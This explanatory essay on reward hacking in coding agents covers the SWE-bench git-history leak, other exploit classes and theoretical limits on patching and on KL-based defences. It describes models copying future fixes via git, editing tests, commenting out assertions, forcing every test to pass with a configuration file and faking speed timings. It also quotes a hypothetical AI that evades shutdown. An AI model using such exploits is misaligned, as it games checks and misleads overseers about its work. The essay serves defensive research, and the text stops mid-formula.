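# Whether class-level predictions suffice to prevent AI reward exploitation

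## What is a class-level prediction of reward hacking?

Reward hacking is getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. It is a common problem in artificial intelligence, where developers train and test systems against automatic scores. Anyone who builds such a score can fairly safely predict that some system will exploit a flaw in it, but predicting which flaw is much harder. A class-level prediction is a forecast that some exploit, or some exploit of a given kind, will occur. An exploit-level prediction is a forecast of the particular exploit. The difference matters to defenders because they often learn of the particular exploit only after a system has used it.

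### Scores as proxies

Developers now train language models to write software largely by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind the high-scoring attempts more likely. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how builders usually make such tasks. They take a public software project, pick an old bug report and the change that fixed the bug, and restore the project's files to their state before the fix. The model works as an agent, reading files, editing them and running commands in a loop until it considers the job done. Tests that the agent has not seen then run on the result. These tests fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code, and passing them earns the reward. The task, files, tools and tests together make up the environment, and the part that decides the score is the verifier. Testing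 a finished model on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks) works in much the same way, except that the score is published in a table and not used to train the model.

Such a score is a proxy for what people want. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, gave an example in November 2025. The evaluator wants the agent to fix the issue, but the grading function checks only that the code passes its unit tests. Code can pass those tests without fixing the issue, even when the agent isn't cheating. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that the hand-written tests in SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, are often too weak, so a patch can pass them and leave the bug in place. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that project maintainers would reject many of the changes ("PRs", or pull requests) that the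 automated grader accepts.

Training makes this gap hazardous because, as Gui points out, it reinforces any behaviour that satisfies the reward, whether or not the behaviour solves the problem. The model's motive is irrelevant. CAISI similarly holds that a shortcut spoils a test measurement if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if no rule forbade it and the model had no way of knowing.

### Four degrees of detail

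A prediction of reward hacking can be more or less detailed, and SWE-bench supplies a case that runs through the whole range. The benchmark consists of 2,294 real bug reports and requests from 12 projects in the programming language Python; a subset of 500 that human reviewers checked goes by the name SWE-bench Verified. Someone thinking about its weaknesses in early 2025 could have made any of these forecasts:

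1. Agents will find some way to score on SWE-bench without fixing the bugs.
2. Agents will find answers that the builders left within reach.
3. Agents will find the answers in the version history stored inside each task's environment.
4. An agent will run `git log --all`, find the later change that fixed its bug, and copy it.

The first two are class-level predictions and the last is exploit-level. The forecast about the version history falls between them because it specifies where the exploit will happen but not how.

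Each forecast implies those above it, so the forecasts can only become less probable as they become more detailed. The most general one, that some flaw will turn up, is very likely to be right about a whole benchmark. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built an automated auditor, ran it on ten popular agent benchmarks and got a working exploit on every one. The forecast is much less reliable for a single task. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, told three leading models to look for shortcuts in 1,968 command-line tasks and found exploits in 323 of them, or 16%. The true share may well be higher, because the models could not read the verifiers' source code. Still, a defender who discarded every task because of the general forecast might be discarding mostly sound ones.

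A more specific prediction is less likely to be right, but it narrows the defender's job. A defender who knows only that some flaw exists can isolate the agent, monitor it and distrust surprising scores. One who knows the class of flaw can search the environment for flaws of that kind, and one who knows the location can delete or lock the affected component. Knowing the exact exploit allows the simplest fix, banning one command, but an agent can get around that fix more easily than the others.

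### The repository-history leak

The projects in SWE-bench use git, a version-control system that stores a project as a series of snapshots called commits. To build a task, the benchmark's scripts copied a project with its full history, reset the files to the commit before the published fix, and removed the link to the online original. But a git reset only moves a pointer, and Gui explains that the later commits stay in storage until a separate clean-up deletes them. The fix could therefore still be in the agent's working folder.

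In July 2025, an engineer at Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs AI benchmarks, raised the problem in a side note to a write-up about shrinking the benchmark's disk images. The engineer warned that a sophisticated cheating model could in theory reach the later history by switching to a later version tag or by recovering orphaned commits with a git repair command, but considered this "unlikely to be a problem currently". The history was left in place because the new images had to match the originals.

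In September 2025, Jacob Kahn reported on SWE-bench's public issue tracker that agents were listing the repository's history, finding the later commit with the fix, and using its code. In one transcript quoted on the discussion site Hacker News, the agent observed that later versions of pytest, a Python testing tool, already contained a fix for the bug it was working on, and concluded that it should apply the same fix. Members of the SWE-bench team replied there that they had thought their code hid the future history, but it hadn't, and that they had issued a fix. They also said that only recent models exploited the leak, and in a small fraction of runs. The size of that fraction is uncertain because the team based its estimate on what it called "a quick preliminary search". CAISI later reviewed its own logs and found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had opened future commits in some runs,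 though never the one with the fix for its own task.

Both the benchmark's builders and Epoch's engineer had the class-level prediction. The builders had foreseen that the future history was a danger and had written code to guard against it, but the code was incomplete. Epoch's engineer even knew where the leak was and some of the commands that could exploit it, but kept the history so that the new images would match the originals. The engineer also guessed that the leak was unlikely to matter yet, which proved wrong within about two months. So someone can predict a flaw correctly but misjudge when it will matter, or have another reason to leave it in place.

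The repair did not require knowing the commands. Epoch AI's current set-up, described on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, deletes all history after the original bug report and gives the agent no network access. Deleting the later commits stops agents from finding the fix through the plain listing, the version tags or the orphaned commits. Cutting network access keeps them from finding it online, where CAISI caught OpenAI's o3 reading newer versions of the code on two tasks. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) also concludes that closing only one of these two routes is not enough. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that the history leak later reappeared in SWE-Bench Pro.

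### The main classes of exploit

The history leak belongs to the class of leaked answers, which also includes solutions posted on the web and files that a builder forgot to remove. CAISI once found that agents had discovered the solution to a hacking puzzle in one of its own configuration files. Four other classes recur in the published cases.

An agent may alter the tests or the grader. CAISI saw several models edit the test files on SWE-bench Verified, but the edits failed because the scoring system restores those files before it grades. This defence reverses any edit to the files on its list but leaves new files in place. Wang and colleagues exploited this gap with a nine-line configuration file that the testing tool loads automatically and that changes every test's reported result to a pass. The exploit worked on almost every task in the benchmark.

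Special-casing of visible tests means writing code that gives the right output for the cases the tests check but does not work in general. An agent can sometimes do this without seeing the tests, by inferring from the bug report what they must check. CAISI found that OpenAI's o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks by special-casing in this way or by removing checks already in the code. In one task, the bug was that an assertion (a check that halts the program if it fails) failed when it should not have. The model turned the assertion into a comment so that it no longer ran.

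When a verifier measures a quantity such as speed, the agent can falsify the measurement. KernelBench, a benchmark for fast graphics-processor code, times each program with an ordinary Python function. Zhong and colleagues describe how an agent can replace that function with one that always returns zero, which makes the reported speedup infinite. Speedup is the reference program's running time divided by that of the agent's program, so an agent can also inflate it by slowing down the reference program. One of their attacking agents did this and recorded a speedup of 93,862 times.

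When no program can grade the work, developers often use a second language model as the judge. An agent can then raise its score by tailoring its output to what the judge scores highly. In the crudest form, which Wang and colleagues list as a separate class, the output contains text that the judge treats as an instruction to give a higher score.

No standard list of classes exists. CAISI uses two: getting answers from outside the task and gaming the grader. Wang and colleagues use eight. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) sorts 3,632 recorded hacks into eleven overlapping categories. The most common category, with 2,243 hacks, is implementations that pass the tests but contain no real logic. In 529 hacks, the agent read the verifier's source or its answer key. These agents had instructions to cheat, so the counts show which hacks were available and easy, but give little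 evidence of how often an agent would use them unprompted.

How useful a class-level prediction is depends partly on how broad the class is. A very broad class adds almost nothing to the prediction that some flaw will turn up, while a very narrow one nearly describes a specific exploit. Wang and colleagues derived their eight classes from past incidents and checked that the classes fit all the incidents they had reviewed, but the next incident may not fit. Even when a class is correct, preventing the exploits in it can take a good deal more work. One task in the collection of Zhong and colleagues asks the agent to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed it with fake software packages, with a fake process, and with a replacement for the display program that simply printed the three expected lines, so blocking any one of these exploits leaves the other two.

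### What "suffice" can mean

Whether a class-level prediction suffices depends on what the defender needs, and there are at least four possibilities.

The most demanding standard of prevention is that no exploit succeeds. Restoring the test files before grading meets this standard for one part of one environment, without anyone having to predict a particular edit. It is hard to meet for a whole environment, because leaving even one exploit open counts as failure and the defender has to block exploits that nobody has thought of.

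A developer in the middle of a training run may settle for catching exploits before training reinforces them. An occasional successful exploit does little damage if someone notices it and removes the reward. Developers can look for exploits by regularly reading samples of the model's work. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* mentions this practice along with metrics beyond the pass rate. The reader doesn't need a list of exploits in advance, but would probably miss an exploit that was rare or looked like honest work.

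The aim may instead be to limit harm. The agents Gui tested searched the whole file system for answers, but they ran in a disposable container with no network, so they could reach only the container's contents. On a programmer's own computer, the same commands would have reached private files and passwords. The container limits the damage from every class of exploit, including those that still raise the score.

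Finally, it may be enough to catch exploits after the fact, in time to repair the damage. CAISI found its cases by searching old logs, and it advises evaluators to share transcripts so that others can search too. Repairing a benchmark is fairly easy, because evaluators can fix the environment, run the models again and correct the results table. Repair is harder when a model has already learned to cheat and customers are already using it.

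The answer may differ among the four. By the strictest standard, the SWE-bench case was a failure, because agents did copy fixes. As far as anyone knows, the only harm was some inflated scores, and the benchmark's team could repair the containers. It is doubtful that anyone caught the behaviour before training reinforced it, since one member of the team suspected that the recent models had learned it from reward hacking during training.

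Most of the experimental evidence concerns three defences. Hardening changes an environment so that fewer exploits work in it. Monitoring uses a second model, a probe of the agent's internal activity, or a fixed procedure to check the agent's behaviour for signs of reward hacking. Evaluation measures how readily a model cheats when it gets the chance, ideally before anyone relies on it. These defences differ in what they need from a prediction. To harden an environment, someone has to use the predicted class to locate the specific flaw, or redesign the environment so that no flaw of that class can arise. A monitor can in principle react to suspicious behaviour without identifying a flaw, and an evaluator can plant a flaw and observe how the model responds.

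## Does closing known exploits ever finish the job?

The simplest way to harden an environment is to block each exploit after it turns up, which is how the SWE-bench team repaired the history leak. If an environment had a short, fixed list of flaws, the defender would eventually fix them all. But according to a long-standing argument in AI safety, the system will move on to another exploit after each repair. If that is right, the forecast that another exploit will turn up stays true after every repair, and a defender who works only from known exploits will never block them all.

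### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, set out the argument in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. Suppose an AI picks whichever option scores highest on some criterion, and that option, X, is bad. If the programmers add a penalty that they think covers everything bad about X, the AI is likely to choose the option most similar to X that escapes the penalty, because whatever made X score well usually makes similar options score well too.

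His example is an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and does small favours. Encouraged, the programmers make it more capable, and it begins to consider giving people heroin. They penalise that, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the prohibited list, so it plans research into a drug that isn't on the list. Further penalties lead it to build a separate machine that gives people heroin, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign for voluntary use. After one more penalty, the AI goes back to small favours, and all seems well. But it keeps getting more capable until nobody can edit it against its will, and then it thinks of altering people's brains so that they make their own opiates.

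The AI's goal stays the same while its range of options grows, so the lack of new exploits near the end is poor evidence that the penalties are complete. They cover only the exploits the AI could think of at the time.

Yudkowsky claims that this happens only when three conditions hold. The system must be searching for whatever satisfies its criterion, the domain must be too rich for anyone to check all the neighbours of a forbidden option, and the programmers must lack an exact test of what they want. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet the second condition, because a programmer can forbid the centre square and confirm that no other square plays the same role. Chess doesn't meet the third. Although the game is complicated, its rules define winning exactly, so a chess program doesn't need an endless series of patches to its goal.

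Coding environments seem to meet all three conditions. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever raises the score, a command line offers a vast number of ways to reach a file, and a test suite only partly checks that a bug is gone. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training agents across several kinds of task, describes neighbouring exploits. In one environment the model read the published fix out of the git history. In another it copied the code it needed from a folder left over from the build process, and in a third it used a parallel source directory. Each route led to an existing copy of the answer, and banning git commands would have left the other two open. The developers removed the revealing history, the build leftovers, the installed copies of the project and the parallel directories. But the routes appeared in different environments, so the example doesn't show a model moving from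 one to the next after a repair.

A comment under *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a LessWrong post, quotes Douglas Lenat's account of Eurisko, a program he used to design fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to keep part of its tonnage out of battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line, which the rules allowed. The tournament directors changed the rules, but Lenat reports that the changes created more loopholes than they removed. One new loophole allowed a ship to sink itself when damaged so that it wouldn't make the fleet less agile.

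Arbital's *Patch resistance* calls a problem patch-resistant if most simple solutions will fail and recreate the difficulty somewhere else, though the problem may still have a solution. Yudkowsky traces most cases to two causes. The first is that some behaviour, such as staying switched on, helps an AI with almost any goal. If the programmers penalise the AI for deleting its shutdown code, it may write a function that restarts it after shutdown, and if they penalise that, it may build another agent to continue its work. The second is that what people want is too complicated for a simple description, so the option that best fits the description is rarely the one they had in mind. Reward hacking on coding tasks comes mainly from this second cause, with the tests as the simple description.

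Yudkowsky also expects that if a system needed repeated patching before it worked at one level of capability, the patches will fail badly at a much higher level.

A commenter on the first Arbital page, whom Yudkowsky calls Paul, agreed with most of this but drew a different conclusion. He doubted that anyone would build a system that maximises an explicit quantity minus some ad hoc penalties, because the design looked doomed from the start and reasonable people would be working on others. Yudkowsky suspected that they really disagreed about whether advanced agents would maximise anything over a rich space, and he expected that they would. For coding agents, Yudkowsky's guess has held up better so far. Developers train them to maximise an explicit score and patch the environment when an agent finds an exploit.

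*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* proposes using the patches as examples to learn from instead. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, then a blue one, then a red one. Its owner could keep adding rules about colours, or the robot could infer from the first few rules that it shouldn't break vases. This would turn a list of exploit-level patches into a class-level rule. But several rules will fit the same examples, and the robot may learn the wrong one. A commenter noted that learning works well when the unwanted rule is the more complicated one and "fails terribly if the reverse is the case". The post's author has since written that they no longer really agree with the post.

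### A theorem about proxies

Yudkowsky's argument is informal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved a related mathematical result. They work with policies, where a policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Let J(π) stand for the total reward that a policy π can expect. A proxy reward is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that it ranks in the wrong order:

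J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′), but J_true(π) < J_true(π′).

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and a policy change that raises the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Rewarding both the attic and the bedroom makes the proxy unhackable, because any plan that scores higher on it cleans at least one more of those two rooms and can lose at most the kitchen, so the owner never ends up with fewer clean rooms.

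That last result depends on the robot either always or never cleaning a given room. It can fail if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else gets a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 0.5. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic 40% of the time, gets a proxy reward of 0.4 and a true reward of 1.4. The proxy ranks the first robot higher, although its true reward is lower. Because random policies can differ by an arbitrarily small amount on the proxy, the value of the omitted room can outweigh that difference.

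The general proof relies on expected reward being a weighted sum of the rewards for each action in each state, where the weight is how often the policy takes that action there (with later steps counting for less). Two such sums can avoid every disagreement across a whole region of policies only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. So over all stochastic policies, an unhackable proxy either gives every policy the same value, which makes it useless, or ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. Considering only policies that score close to the best possible, or only those that are nearly deterministic, doesn't help because both sets still contain a region to which the proof applies.

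A defender therefore can't make a score safe against every conceivable policy by repairing it, unless the repair makes its ranking perfect. But Skalse and colleagues also proved that for any finite set of policies there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this second theorem needs a small extra condition, which excludes sets of policies whose patterns of behaviour all lie along a single line. The theorem applies to the robot that either cleans a room or doesn't, since it has only eight policies. However, the theorem guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, and the developer's test suite may not be that proxy.

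Neither theorem predicts which policies training will reach. A proxy counts as hackable if it misranks two policies, even if no training run would ever come near them. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They advise limiting the possible policies or the optimisation, or else giving up optimising rewards. For example, cutting an agent's network access limits its policies by ruling out every plan that involves a download.

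*Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects the strict definition and starts from proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the model before training. Such a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired proxies are not hackable in this sense. This guarantee is useful but modest, because a model could do better overall than its starting point and still cheat on some tasks.

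Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, are more pessimistic. They make five assumptions and derive that an optimised agent will neglect whatever its evaluation leaves out. They also argue that evaluation covers a shrinking share of what matters as agents gain tools, because the number of tool combinations grows much faster than the evaluation can. However, they assume that the optimisation is effective, so their conclusions may not apply when a defender faces an optimiser that is only moderately effective.

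### Closing what this optimiser would find

A defender faces one model, trained for a limited time in a particular environment. A flaw that the model never finds does no harm, so the defender need only close the flaws it would find. Some developers already work to this standard. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a "hack agent" that probes the training environments for leaks and other weaknesses. The developers used its findings to tighten the environments and ran it again, until it could no longer find an exploit in any of them. Zhong and colleagues use a similar loop, which ends when the hacker finds nothing more or the budget runs out.

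Models seem to leave many open flaws alone. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) used one-shot attacks to find that 9 of the 112 tasks in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, would accept a wrong solution. A model reviewed 1,344 results from the benchmark's public leaderboard and found 12 wrong passes, under 1%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one counts tasks and the other counts results, and a wrong pass may be a mistake rather than an exploit. Still, we would expect this gap if most open flaws went unused.

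The defender succeeds if it closes every flaw that the optimiser would find. Suppose an environment has 20 independent flaws, and the defender closes each with probability 0.9, while the optimiser would find each with probability 0.5. The probability that the defender misses a given flaw and the optimiser finds it is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The probability that this happens for none of the 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. So there is about a 64% chance that the optimiser exploits at least one flaw, even though the defender closes 90% of them on average.

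This calculation makes all flaws equally hard to find, which is unrealistic. Suppose 10 of them are easy, and the optimiser finds each with probability 0.9 and the defender with probability 0.99. The other 10 are hard, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.81. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.9, but an easy flaw does harm with probability 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, and a hard one with probability 0.19 × 0.1 = 0.019. The overall risk is 1 − 0.991^10 × 0.981^10, or about 25%. The defender still leaves two flaws open on average, but they are nearly always hard ones, which the optimiser rarely finds.

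The risk can also rise to 85%, with the same averages, if the defender is better at finding the flaws that the optimiser tends to miss. This could happen if human reviewers looked for the mistakes people usually make while the model searched in ways they hadn't considered. The share of flaws a defender has closed is therefore a poor guide to safety.

| Case | First 10 flaws: optimiser / defender | Other 10 flaws: optimiser / defender | Risk of at least one exploit |
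|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws alike | 0.5 / 0.9 | 0.5 / 0.9 | 64% |
| Both find the same flaws easy | 0.9 / 0.99 | 0.1 / 0.81 | 25% |
| Defender is weak where the optimiser is strong | 0.9 / 0.81 | 0.1 / 0.99 | 85% |
| Same flaws easy, stronger optimiser | 0.9 / 0.99 | 0.5 / 0.81 | 66% |
| Both stronger | 0.9 / 0.99 | 0.9 / 0.99 | 17% |

A more capable optimiser undoes most of the benefit of overlap. If its chance of finding each hard flaw increases from 0.1 to 0.5 and nothing else changes, the risk rises from 25% to 66%. If it finds every flaw, the risk is 89%, about the same as when all flaws are alike (88%). Flaws that were safe to leave open become unsafe, even though the environment has no new ones. Yudkowsky similarly predicted that patches that worked at a lower level of capability would fail at a higher one.

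The defender can keep up by also searching with a stronger model. If both sides come to find all 20 flaws as readily as they found the easy ones, the risk falls to 17%. This is a good reason to test a hardened verifier against a stronger hacker than the one that helped to build it, as Zhong and colleagues do. It is also a reason to repeat the search during training, because the optimiser changes as it learns. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning is associated with substantially higher rates of reward hacking on identical tasks. The higher rates may reflect willingness to cheat as much as skill, but either would make the model more likely to use an open flaw.

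In this calculation, class-level knowledge can lower the risk by reducing the number of flaws. If the defender can redesign the environment so that 10 of the 20 original flaws can't arise, the risk drops from 64% to 40%, even if nobody has found those 10 individually. But the calculation assumes that repairing one flaw doesn't open another, which conflicts with the argument about unblocked strategies.

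### SocioHack: patching after every success

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, ran an experiment in which every successful exploit led to a patch. Their benchmark, SocioHack, has 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 reconstruct real regulations on matters such as insider trading, airline tickets and drug patents, as they stood before amendments closed known loopholes. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the remaining 20 are the same planted cases retold in invented worlds.

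The main model they trained was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model. In each round it read the rules, the scoring scheme and the patches so far, then wrote six plans. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, simulated each plan's actions, their consequences and the points they earned. A plan that broke a patch got no reward, while one that complied got extra reward if it beat the best score so far. Gemini then turned each successful loophole into a new patch for the next round. The standard run had ten rounds. Nobody told the model to look for loopholes, but the reward favoured any new and better route that the patches allowed.

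On the real regulations, the trained model's strategies matched 61.25% of the historical amendments (recall), and 90.85% of its strategies matched at least one amendment (precision). Gemini also labeled which pairs matched, and its labels agreed with those of human judges on 93 of 100 pairs.

The recall figure is weaker evidence for the effect of training than it first appears. Without any training or patches, the same model recovered 53.75% of the amendments when it wrote the same number of plans. On the invented worlds, this sampling did better than training, with 60.60% against 52.10%. Broad plans can also match many amendments at once. One plan for cheap air travel matched nine of the ten in its environment. An untrained model that saw a growing list of patches, as the trained one did, is a better comparison. It recovered only 42.81%, so training seems to be what kept the model finding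 ways round the patches.

Liu and colleagues then extended the run to 100 rounds in five of the environments. In the one on drug patents, the model found 64 distinct loopholes and the system accumulated 58 patches. The one on airline tickets ended with 65 loopholes and 54 patches. Many patches banned the wording of an exploit but not its mechanism, like the rule against breaking white vases. Later plans often used the same mechanism in language that sounded more compliant. The patches had some effect, since scores in most of the environments peaked early and then declined, but the model kept finding new loopholes throughout the 100 rounds.

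Raising the penalties did little better. The researchers multiplied the points lost for bad outcomes by up to 20, which delayed the first loophole but left recall roughly the same. They also asked the model to judge its own strategies, and it flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative. This makes it seem less likely that a model will infer the general rule behind a list of patches, though these models weren't trained to do so.

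The model may have been exploiting the simulator rather than the rules. Human annotators accepted the simulator's reading of the plans in 89.8% of their judgements. When Liu and colleagues asked the model which of two plans the simulator would score higher, it was right 53.7% of the time, little better than guessing. They take this as evidence that the loopholes lie in the rules. The evidence isn't conclusive, because training could fit a model's plans to the simulator's quirks without enabling the model to predict the simulator's scores.

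Another limit is that the researchers tested no closed frontier model and no agent that used tools, though four other open-weight models recovered between 46% and 52% of the amendments. A language model wrote the patches, and a careful human drafter might have written deeper ones. No one searched for loopholes before training began. The experiment is therefore good evidence against repairing exploits one at a time as they appear, but weaker evidence against a thorough search beforehand.

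Human rule-makers have had similar trouble with drug patents, and after more than 20 years legislators are still closing loopholes in the same law. The first patch in the model's environment stopped drug companies from obtaining repeated 30-month delays to a cheaper generic version, as a US law had done in 2003. The next ones restricted payments to generic makers for staying out of the market, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later patches limited product hopping, in which a company moves patients to a slightly altered drug before the generic arrives. Bills against that were still before Congress in 2026. The model may have read about this in its original training data, so its discoveries may owe something to memory, which the legislators could not rely on.

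## Can training be changed so that no exploit need be named?

A developer can change how the model learns from its score instead of repairing the environment after each exploit. Some methods limit how hard training pushes the score up, in the hope that the model won't reach the exploits. Others let the model exploit the score but try to change what it learns from doing so. Both approaches start from the general prediction that some exploit exists.

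### When to stop optimising

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the true reward changes as a model optimises a proxy for it. The proxies were reward models, which learn from examples to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and counted its score as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, from which the smaller proxies learned. When the researchers optimised language models against these proxies, the true reward rose at first and later fell, even though the proxy score kept rising.

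They related the true reward to how far the model had moved from its starting point. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which for a trained policy π and a base policy π₀ is

KL = Σ π(x) log(π(x) / π₀(x)),

summed over all possible outputs x. It is zero when the policies are identical, and it grows as the trained policy favours outputs that used to be rare. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

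The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This moves the policy by log n − (n − 1)/n nats, or about 6 nats for n = 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward follows

R = d(α − βd),

where α reflects how fast the reward rises at first and β how fast the gains erode. The slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/(2β), which is the best place to stop. At twice that distance, the true reward is back where it started. If α/(2β) were 2, for example, the peak would come at 4 nats, or about 150 samples. For reinforcement learning the formula is R = d(α − β log d), which peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

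Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

A developer can stop at the peak without knowing what the proxy gets wrong, but estimating α and β requires a trusted measure of the true reward, such as human ratings of a sample of answers. The stopping point also depends on the method, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. Many developers subtract a KL penalty from the reward instead of stopping at a chosen point. In these experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and didn't raise the true reward at any given KL distance,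 though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Training the proxy on more comparisons raises the peak true reward, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the peak grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases that square root by only about 40%.

These curves may not describe a coding agent well. They come from reward models whose errors grow gradually, whereas an exploit such as ending the program before the tests run either works or doesn't. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and cautioned that the formulas might not hold for models that could.

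### Quantilisation

Quantilisation limits optimisation more directly. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *New paper* (2015) summarises it. The designer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a human would be likely to take. The agent ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, with actions weighted by their base probabilities.

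The guarantee holds because restricting the choice to a fraction q of the distribution multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. The expected harm, whatever its cause, is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, and nobody has to specify which actions are harmful. An agent that picks from the top 10% does at most ten times the base distribution's expected harm, and one that picks from the top 1% does at most a hundred times.

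The guarantee is only useful if the base distribution is fairly safe. *When to use quantilization* defends this assumption by arguing that a teacher may forget some failures when writing a reward, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. That is reasonable when the base is a careful person, but less so when it is a language model that already cheats in 1% of its attempts, because an agent that picks from the top 1% could then cheat every time.

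MIRI reports that ordinary quantilisers also do badly in repeated games. One reason to worry about repetition is that increases in probability can multiply. Choosing from the top 10% can make an action up to 10 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so three separate choices can make a particular sequence of actions up to 1,000 times as likely. Choosing among whole sequences avoids this, but someone then has to define a base distribution over them.

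Best-of-n sampling has a similar bound, since n attempts can make any output at most n times as likely. Suppose the base model uses some exploit once in 10,000 attempts, and the exploit always gets the top score. Best-of-100 sampling would then produce it about 1% of the time. With n at 60,000, the largest value Gao and colleagues tried, it would appear more than 99% of the time.

### What a rare exploit costs

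A KL limit gives weaker protection because it restricts the average shift in log-probability, not the increase in any one output's probability. Suppose the base model uses an exploit with probability p. A policy that always uses the exploit but otherwise behaves like the base model has a KL divergence from it of only log(1/p) nats, or about 9.2 nats for p = 0.0001. Best-of-60,000 sampling is about 10 nats from its base model, and reinforcement learning usually moves a policy much further. A limit loose enough for useful training may therefore allow the model to use the exploit every time.

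Using the exploit only some of the time results in an even smaller divergence. The table gives the KL divergence and another measure of distance, the chi-squared (χ²) divergence.

| Share of answers that use the exploit | KL divergence (nats) | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 100 |
| 100% | 9.2 | 9,999 |

The problem is probably worse for agents. A long coding session contains thousands of small choices, and useful training may shift many of them slightly, which adds up to a large change. The exploit may require only one unusual command. A limit on the total change over a session that is loose enough to allow all the useful changes would also allow that command.

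### Heavy-tailed errors

Whether a KL penalty works also depends on how often the score is very wrong. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy score as the true value plus an error. They call the error heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. They prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy, but their true value is no better than the base policy's.

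If the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed, a trained policy can raise its average score while staying close to the base policy by producing extreme outputs very rarely. Suppose it produces outputs that score above 1,000 with probability 0.001, which adds about 1 or more to its average score. If the base policy's chance of exceeding a score t is 1/t², which is heavy-tailed, it produces such outputs with probability one in a million, and the KL divergence between the two policies is about 0.006 nats. If the trained policy instead exceeds a score of one million with probability one in a million, its average score still rises by about 1 or more, but the divergence is only about 0.00001 nats. If the base policy's chance falls as e^(−t), which is light-tailed, the first change produces a divergence of about 1 nat, and raising the threshold for the same gain doesn't reduce it.

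The result reverses when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. If the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty then lets that value grow without bound. Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that real errors seem to violate it.

Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed. They then searched for token sequences that fooled one of the models, but a policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the original policy and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The theorem shows only that the bad low-KL policies exist, and they don't claim that training will always find them.

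The theorem doesn't apply to scores with an upper limit, which rules out most coding environments, where tests either pass or fail. It does apply to environments that reward speed, because a falsified speedup, like those on KernelBench, can be arbitrarily large. A developer can cap the reward for speed without knowing how an agent might falsify a speedup. The cap prevents one absurd result from dominating the average, but the agent can still reach the cap by cheating.

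### A steeper penalty

*Correlated Proxies* replaces the KL penalty with one based on χ² divergence, which is the average of π(x)/π₀(x) − 1 over the trained policy's outputs. Because it uses the ratio itself and not its logarithm, it punishes rare outputs much more heavily, as the table shows. The paper also proves that, under this penalty, the improvement in true reward is at least

(1/r) × [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) χ²)],

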